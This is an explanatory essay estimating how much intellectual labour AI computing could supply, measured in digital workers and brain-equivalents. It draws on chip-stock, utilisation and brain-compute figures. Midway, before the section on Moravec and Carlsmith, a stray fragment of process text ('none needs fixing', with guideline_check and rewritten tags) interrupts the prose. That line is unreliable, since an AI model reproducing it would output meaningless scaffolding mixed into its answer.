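# Whether AI could supply more intellectual labour than humanity, and the energy that would take

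## What the claim says and how it can be calculated

Intellectual labour is work done by thinking, such as reading, reasoning, planning, designing, writing and deciding. Until recently, human brains did nearly all of it. Some researchers now argue that computers running artificial intelligence (AI) could supply more of it than humanity does. This claim is about quantity, so its truth depends on things people can count or at least estimate, such as how many computers there are, how much computing a day's thinking takes and how much electricity the computers draw. Existing estimates differ by factors of hundreds, mostly because one or two of these quantities are very hard to measure.

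The argument for the claim starts from the slow growth of the human supply of intellectual labour. *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (Grace, 2026) describes AI as the industrialisation of cognitive labour, which has been expensive and slow to scale while it came only from brains. A larger population has more thinkers, but each takes some twenty years to raise and educate, and every new person also adds to the demand for thinking. Tools and concepts make a brain more productive but don't replace it. Even the number of researchers, which grows much faster than the population, rose by only 4.4% a year between 2015 and 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). At that rate it doubles in about 16 years.

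An AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers. Any computer with enough memory can run a copy, and the copy has all the original's skills from the start. The supply of AI labour can therefore grow as fast as factories produce chips, and faster if better software lets each chip run more copies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that companies can double the number of chips they run in a year, which is impossible for the human population. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised its spending on computing from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the same contrast to argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

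All this assumes that AI can do the work, since running more copies of a system does not help with a job it cannot do. Counts of AI labour therefore usually use "digital workers". One digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much as one person in an eight-hour day, on tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at around 7 million digital workers, but added that this did not mean OpenAI could take over 7 million jobs. "Parity" is the point at which AI labour equals some stated human total.

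### Terms and units

Developers *train* a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a task is called *inference*. Inference depends on training, but only inference produces labour that anyone outside the developer can use.

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word page is roughly 1,000 tokens. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Many models use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for any one token. As Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* explains, each active weight contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 100 billion active weights therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token,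 or about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> (a 2 followed by 14 zeros) for the page, plus some extra for relating each token to the text before it.

A chip with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s could in principle process that page in a fifth of a second. Real chips run well below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for weights and other data from memory. *Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that real work achieves. Operators raise it by serving many users at once, so that each time the chip loads weights, it uses them for all of those users. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30% for inference, and long texts tend to lower it because they place more demand on memory. At 20% utilisation, the page takes one second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

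Two units of electricity are easy to mix up. A *watt* is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. A *watt-hour* is an amount of energy, one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules. A heater rated at 1,000 watts uses 2,000 watt-hours in two hours. For data centres, the usual units are the gigawatt (a billion watts) and the terawatt-hour (a trillion watt-hours). A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Multiplying the energy a chip uses, in joules, by its *compute efficiency*, the number of operations it performs per joule, gives the total number of operations.

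### The formula

These quantities combine into one formula:

$$\text{number of AI workers} = \frac{\text{power for AI} \times \text{compute efficiency} \times \text{share used for inference} \times \text{utilisation}}{\text{computing power per worker}}$$

Power for AI is the number of watts that reach the AI computing equipment. A data centre draws more than this from the grid because cooling and power conversion use some of the electricity, so this *facility overhead* must first be subtracted. Watts are joules per second, so multiplying them by operations per joule gives the combined peak speed of all the chips in FLOP/s. Anyone who already knows the number and types of chips can start from that speed, without using power or operations per joule.

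The calculation counts only the share of computing power used for inference, which excludes training and experiments. Epoch AI put that share at about 44% for OpenAI in 2025. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, puts training at 30–40% of AI electricity, which would leave 60–70% for inference. These figures need not conflict, because the first covers a single frontier company, where experiments take a large part of the budget, and the second covers AI in general. The calculation then multiplies peak speed by utilisation to get the speed achieved in real work.

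The denominator is the computing power one AI worker needs to keep pace with one person. Some analysts take it from estimates of what a human brain computes. Others multiply the FLOP per token by the number of tokens a model uses to do an hour of human work. Both methods are uncertain. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that derives energy demand from labour, identifies tokens per unit of useful work as a poorly measured variable.

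An example with invented numbers shows how the formula behaves.

| Term | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Power for AI | 10 gigawatts (10<sup>10</sup> watts) |
| Compute efficiency | 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule |
| Share used for inference | 50% |
| Utilisation | 20% |
| Computing power per worker | 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s |

Multiplying power by efficiency gives 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. Half of that goes to inference, and a fifth of that half becomes real work, leaving 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. At 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per AI worker, this is enough to run ten million workers at once.

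If a worker actually needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, ten times the assumed amount, the answer drops to one million. If utilisation is also 2% instead of 20%, it drops to 100,000. The terms multiply, so two tenfold errors make a hundredfold error. Errors can also cancel. If utilisation is 2% and a worker needs only 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, the answer is ten million again, even though both assumed inputs were wrong. Agreement between two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either has its inputs right. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a guess of 20% is at most five times too low, but computing power per worker has no such limit and causes most of the disagreement.

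*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) does the division in tokens instead of FLOP, and its result is similarly sensitive to a single uncertain term. The paper estimates that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. The paper then allows the 500,000 to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. That range also assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

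### Three human totals

Whether 20 million is a lot depends on the comparison, and "more than humanity" can refer to at least three different totals.

The smallest group is the world's researchers. The UN Statistics Division counts 1,486 per million people for 2023, or about 12 million in a population of 8 billion. "Ten million" is a round figure for this. The count is in full-time equivalents, which Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2025) defines as the hours actually spent on research and development divided by normal working hours. A lecturer who spends half the week teaching and half on research counts as half a researcher.

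The comparison also needs the size of the world's workforce. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, projects an unemployment rate of 4.9% for 2026, or 186 million people, as UN News (2026) reported. Dividing 186 million by 4.9% gives a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom about 3.6 billion have work. The figures for 2024 in the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) imply about 3.5 billion. Figures for informal workers, who lack contracts or social protection, give a similar total. The ILO expects about 2.1 billion of them, and the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* puts them at 57.9% of all employment, which also implies about 3.6 billion people in work. A round 3.5 billion is close enough, given how uncertain the AI side of the comparison is. It is a generous measure of human intellectual labour, though,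 since it includes everyone who farms, builds, drives or cleans for a living, and employers pay for those jobs mostly for reasons other than the thought they take.

The largest total counts everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people in July 2026 according to *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026) from JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research institute. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. This total includes children and pensioners, as well as the unpaid thinking that goes into running a household or caring for a relative, which employment statistics mostly leave out.

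The world's workforce is 350 times the number of researchers, and its whole population is 830 times that number, so the claim can easily be true when AI is compared with one group and false when it is compared with another. Twenty million AI researchers would be twice the number of human researchers but less than 1% of the workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The low end is below the number of human researchers, and the high end is under 6% of the workforce. That calculation covers one company, so a worldwide count would be higher.

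### Hours

The formula gives the number of AI workers running at the same time, each at the pace of a person at work. A full-time employee works about 40 hours a week, so a system that runs all 168 hours does the work of 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees. The ten million systems in the invented example would therefore match 42 million people. Matching a workforce of 3.5 billion would take about 830 million systems running around the clock, and matching ten million researchers would take about 2.4 million.

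It is easy to apply this factor twice. A count based on tokens usually divides the tokens that computers can produce in 24 hours by the tokens that match a person's eight-hour day, so it already includes a factor of three for evenings and nights. Only the weekend factor of 1.4 (seven days against five) is left to apply, which gives the full 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. The 20 million researchers above were counted this way, and they correspond to about 7 million systems running at once.

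The total for all 8.3 billion people should be based on waking hours rather than a 40-hour week, because people also think when they are not at work. At 16 waking hours a day, a person has 112 hours a week, and the advantage of a system that runs nonstop falls to a factor of 1.5.

### Capacity and work done

The formula measures *capacity*, the work that the machines could do if they always had suitable tasks. The work they actually do can be much less. Epoch AI estimated both for GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in 2025. Based on the hardware, it estimated that the company could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Based on usage, it estimated that the company actually generated about 20 trillion, assuming about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software to the model. These estimates are so coarse that the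 machines could have been running at anywhere from a fifth of their capacity to all of it.

The gap looks far wider in *Photons = Tokens*, which estimates world demand in 2024 at about 125 tokens per person per day. Its capacity figures assume that all AI electricity goes to inference, at 0.0005 watt-hours per token. At that rate, one terawatt-hour produces 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, enough to give everyone on Earth nearly 700 a day for a year, and the lower of the paper's two figures for annual AI electricity use is 65 terawatt-hours. Only part of the difference is idle machinery, because training takes 30–40% of the electricity and the demand figure is shaky. Companies disclose their token counts selectively, and some count only output tokens while others include input tokens.

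A headcount of AI systems can also exceed capacity. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that capacity limits how many AI minds can be active at once, and that most long-lived AI systems might need to run only occasionally. If each ran for one hour in a hundred, the same chips could support a hundred times as many systems, but the total hours of labour would not increase. A count of AI workers therefore has to include only the systems working at a given time. The paper also predicts that, where capacity falls short of demand, economic pressure will lead companies to add chips and use their existing ones more fully, so a utilisation of 10% this year may be a poor guide to next year's.

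## How much AI computing power exists

No public register lists the world's AI chips, and most of the companies that design them don't publish how many they sell, so estimates of the total start from financial data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, combines company accounts, remarks by executives, analysts' reports and news coverage to estimate sales by the largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

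Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the computing power that Epoch AI counts. The company reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers split this revenue between chip models, mostly by using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divide each part by an estimated average price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 sold in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which are about 8% too high and 15% too low.

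The other designers' computing power is harder to estimate. Google doesn't disclose how many of its own TPU chips it buys, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays its supplier Broadcom and divides that by a chip price estimated from the cost of the parts. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists some large later corrections. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% after changing its assumptions about which models Google had bought. In March, it used figures from Amazon to cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Even so, most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span only a factor of about two, which is small compared with the uncertainty over how much computing power one AI worker needs.

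The database leaves out smaller chip designers, Nvidia's gaming chips and Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars. Nvidia's figures begin in 2022 and those for most other designers in 2024. The database also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. None of this changes the total much, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years' chips make up most of the stock. A bigger problem is that the database counts chips when they are delivered, and a delivered chip may go unused for months before it is installed in a working data centre.

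### The total and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. The Nvidia data behind that figure ended in late October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* had a fuller count of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

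Epoch AI fitted a trend to the computing power sold each quarter since 2022 and found that it grew 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. That period includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds that since 2024 they have grown about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

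Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the most recent figure, from November 2026, as growth of 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the totals for the end of 2025 would grow to roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold and 40 million running by the end of 2026. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a quarter or more.

Satellite images offer a partial check that doesn't depend on sales figures. Epoch AI uses them, along with building permits, to track 96 large AI data centres. The one with the most computing power, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the top five together hold 4.4 million. Together, the 96 sites have room for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Four of the biggest average about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and if the rest matched them, the 96 sites would hold about 16 million. That is probably too high, since the biggest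 sites tend to have the newest chips. If it is close, though, these sites alone now hold about as much computing power as the whole world was running a year earlier, so a world total of 40 million is at least plausible.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total, and Epoch AI attributes this lead to the TPUs Google designs for itself. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes.

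The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories get only part of them. Developers rarely reveal which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) works mostly from their spending and the power capacity of their data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

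| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million then running. The rest served smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and systems that generate images or work on biology and robotics. Much of the rest also went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on services such as Instagram and don't do the kind of work a digital worker does. Dividing the world's whole stock of chips by the number needed for one digital worker therefore gives the number of workers the chips could support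 if their owners used them for nothing else.

The leading developers' share of AI computing power is probably rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and finds that it is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

AI developers use chips for research experiments as well as for training and inference. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, press reports indicate that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to research rather than to inference or training runs. Epoch AI finds that by 2025 OpenAI was splitting its computing power about evenly between inference and the combined total of research and training, in line with the 44% inference share given earlier. At that share, about 770,000 of OpenAI's H100-equivalents were serving users at the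 end of 2025.

That number leaves out OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them would add around 25% to OpenAI's total. All of the addition is inference, so the inference share would rise from 44% to about 55%. One half is a reasonable round figure for the inference share worldwide.

### Why peak speed overstates useful capacity

An H100-equivalent is a measure of peak speed, which depends on whether a chip stores each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits make the number less exact, but halving them usually doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed because developers now widely use that format. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers. The same stock of chips therefore looks twice as large in an 8-bit count as in a 16-bit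 one, so comparing it with a brain or a model requires knowing which count the other figure uses.

Memory causes a larger loss. Chips can process a prompt quickly because they handle all its tokens at the same time. But a language model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token. Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, a freely available model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can move 576 terabytes per second, so fetching the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. In that time, the chips could do thousands of times the arithmetic that one token needs.

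Serving many users at once only partly makes up for this, because the system also keeps a record of the preceding text for each user and has to read that record for every token it writes. The record grows with the text. Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million Blackwell chips of this type sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens per second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for prompts of 128,000. Part of that fortyfold drop comes from having sixteen times as much to read. Long prompts are typical of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and are the AI systems most like workers.

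Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs on real hardware and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the bottleneck, and about 30% of their rated memory speed when memory was. The 65% is close to the upper limit, and overall utilisation is much lower because chips also spend time waiting for memory. Epoch AI's assumption of 5% to 30% utilisation for inference is therefore realistic, though it leaves a sixfold uncertainty.

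These figures give the numerator of the formula for the number of AI workers. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 had a combined peak of about 3.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. With half of that used for inference at 5% to 30% utilisation, useful work ran at between 0.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 4.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. For the roughly 40 million running at the end of 2026, the range is 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 12 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

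Peak speed overstates how much work chips can do, but it may understate how fast that amount is growing, because newer chips have more and faster memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times.

### What limits production

An AI chip needs three scarce components: logic dies, which do the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model's weights and feeds them to the logic; and advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough for data to move at the required speed. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic. Phones and personal computers use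 much of the remaining logic, so AI companies could get more by outbidding the makers of those devices, but they had no comparable supply of memory or packaging to bid for.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity. Then memory ran short. All three major suppliers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. Memory's share of spending on chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Advanced logic could be the next constraint, because Rubin and other new chips need a newer manufacturing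 process, and AI will use a larger share of that process's capacity.

The shortage has slowed growth less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts the company could "ship significantly more" but was unsure whether customers would have anywhere to install the chips. The limit on growth has therefore partly shifted from chip factories to data centres and their power supply.

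Epoch AI estimates that total investment in AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects this to rise by 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that the five biggest chip owners were on course to invest more than their operations bring in by the third quarter, so they increasingly depend on lenders and shareholders. In a case study of Anthropic that August, Epoch AI still judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers.

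It could become one within a few years. The leading developers have been expanding faster than the world's stock of chips, partly by taking a larger share of it, and they can't do that indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that once they use most of the stock, continued fourfold annual growth would require total investment to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

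## Counting AI workers by the computing power of a brain

At the end of 2026, the world's AI chips do useful inference at roughly 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 12 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The oldest way to convert that speed into a number of workers is to divide it by an estimate of how many operations per second a human brain performs. The result is a number of *brain-equivalents*. One brain-equivalent is computing power equal to the estimate for one brain, regardless of what software the chips run.

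text's absence of any, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used figures of this kind to forecast when computers would catch up with people. The most detailed study of the question is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do, rather than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

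### Counting spikes and synapses

A brain has around 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry most of its signals. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Each spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Carlsmith's main method is to count these arrivals and assign a number of operations to each.

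Most estimates put the number of synapses in the brain between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>. The average firing rate is harder to measure, because recordings tend to pick up the busiest neurons. Carlsmith therefore gives most weight to estimates based on the brain's energy use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, well below the 100 that some older estimates assumed. Multiplying this rate by the number of synapses gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes arriving at synapses per second.

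In the simplest model of an arrival, the computer just adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. At one operation per arrival, the computer needs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith also allows for up to 100 operations per arrival, to cover what the single addition leaves out, which raises the top of the range to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The effect of a spike builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and one published estimate allows 40 operations for that. Synapses also change strength as the brain learns, and several of the experts thought 1 to 100 operations per arrival would cover this.

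The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. That takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how detailed the model is, or 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain, so the overall range stays the same. Brains also signal in other ways, such as by releasing chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue. Carlsmith's best guess is that these would add little to the total, mainly because computational neuroscientists generally treat them as secondary to spikes and synapses.

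This range could be too low. It counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, even at one operation per update. Single neurons may also do more processing than simple models include. Carlsmith cites work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron. Their network needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, so simulating 100 billion neurons this way would take about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

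The range could also be far too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying the same method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. Its real speed is about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computing power in a similar way. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can often summarise the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons, so a computer might not need to model each neuron. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones.

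### Checks from vision and physics

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, see how much computing they need for it, and scale up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated from experience with robot vision that each detection takes about 100 calculations. At ten detections per second for each fibre, the retina would perform 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so it would perform 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second.

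But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it adapts to different levels of light and anticipates the motion of objects. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, since the networks may be much larger than necessary.

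A similar calculation uses the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, needs 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that speed takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. The remaining steps use numbers that Carlsmith calls "very made-up" in a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). In the middle case, fully human recognition takes 100 times as much computing as the program uses, and recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. That gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain, and other guesses give anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. This mostly overlaps with the range from counting spikes, but the agreement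 is weak evidence because two of the inputs are invented.

Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match a brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace each step, then 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match it. Neither condition is certain. But the brain seems to operate far below this limit, since a typical spike uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

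Overall, Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at every task, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%. The report also gives probabilities for a narrower question, which is how much computing it takes to run a working model of the brain with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse:

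| FLOP/s needed | Probability | What could put the figure in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10<sup>13</sup> | 15% | Neurons fire less often than assumed, or one operation covers several spikes |
| 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 30% | Simple models of neurons and synapses are good enough |
| 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | 30% | Learning and processing inside neurons add up to a hundredfold |
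| 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> | 20% | Synapses need constant updating, or single neurons are very complex |
| Over 10<sup>21</sup> | 5% | The brain relies on processes that digital chips imitate very inefficiently |

### Later estimates

Research since 2020 has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) takes a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s from the literature and uses 10<sup>16</sup> as the central value. Sharma argues that the estimates differ a hundredfold because researchers have not agreed whether to count only the spikes that cross synapses or also the processing inside neurons and the slower chemical signals.

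*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, mainly because it assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. That is the fastest rate a neuron's recovery time allows, and a brain could not sustain it. Carlsmith uses an average of once per second or less.

Estimates for copying a brain in biological detail vary even more. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cites a 2008 study with figures from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. The range is this wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy would need. But an AI worker only has to do the brain's work, not copy its biology, so the upper part of the range has little bearing on the number of AI workers.

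### From chips to brain-equivalents

The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the start of 2026. Each has a peak speed of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which gives a total of 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. These speeds are for 8-bit numbers, which suits the comparison because Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough to model a synapse. The table divides the total by three estimates of the brain's speed, then allows for 20% utilisation and for using only half the chips for inference.

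| FLOP/s per brain | Brain-equivalents at peak speed | At 20% utilisation | With half used for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 30 million | 6 million | 3 million |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 million | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 300,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

Carlsmith considers a wider range possible than these three rows cover. At peak speed, the same chips amount to 3 billion brain-equivalents if a brain needs only 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, and to 30 if it needs 10<sup>21</sup>.

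Sharma estimates AI's computing power from electricity use instead of chip counts. Data centres drew about 47 gigawatts on average in 2024, and Sharma assumes that AI accounted for 5% to 30% of their computing. After subtracting facility overhead and assuming 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, this comes to between 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 11 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, or 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s each. Sharma treats the result as a ceiling on what the hardware could support and uses the brain only as a unit of comparison.

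Whether AI supplies more intellectual labour than humanity can depend entirely on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the larger stock of chips at the end of 2026 could support 2 to 12 million brain-equivalents of useful inference. Matching the world's ten million researchers takes about 2.4 million systems running around the clock, so by this measure AI has probably reached parity with them. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, the chips could support only 200,000 to 1.2 million, too few to match the researchers. Matching the whole workforce takes about 830 million systems, 70 to 400 times as many as the chips could support at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, the bottom of the range from counting spikes, they could support 200 million to 1.2 billion, so AI might already have caught up with the workforce.

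### Software as good as the brain's

A brain-equivalent is a quantity of hardware, and all these numbers assume software that uses each operation as well as a brain does. An H100's peak speed is twice Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but no known program lets one chip do everything a person can.

A computer can be powerful enough to simulate a brain before anyone knows how to write the software, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any laptop could run a simple model of so few cells. But as of Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The obstacle was that researchers didn't know enough about what the neurons do, which faster computers wouldn't fix.

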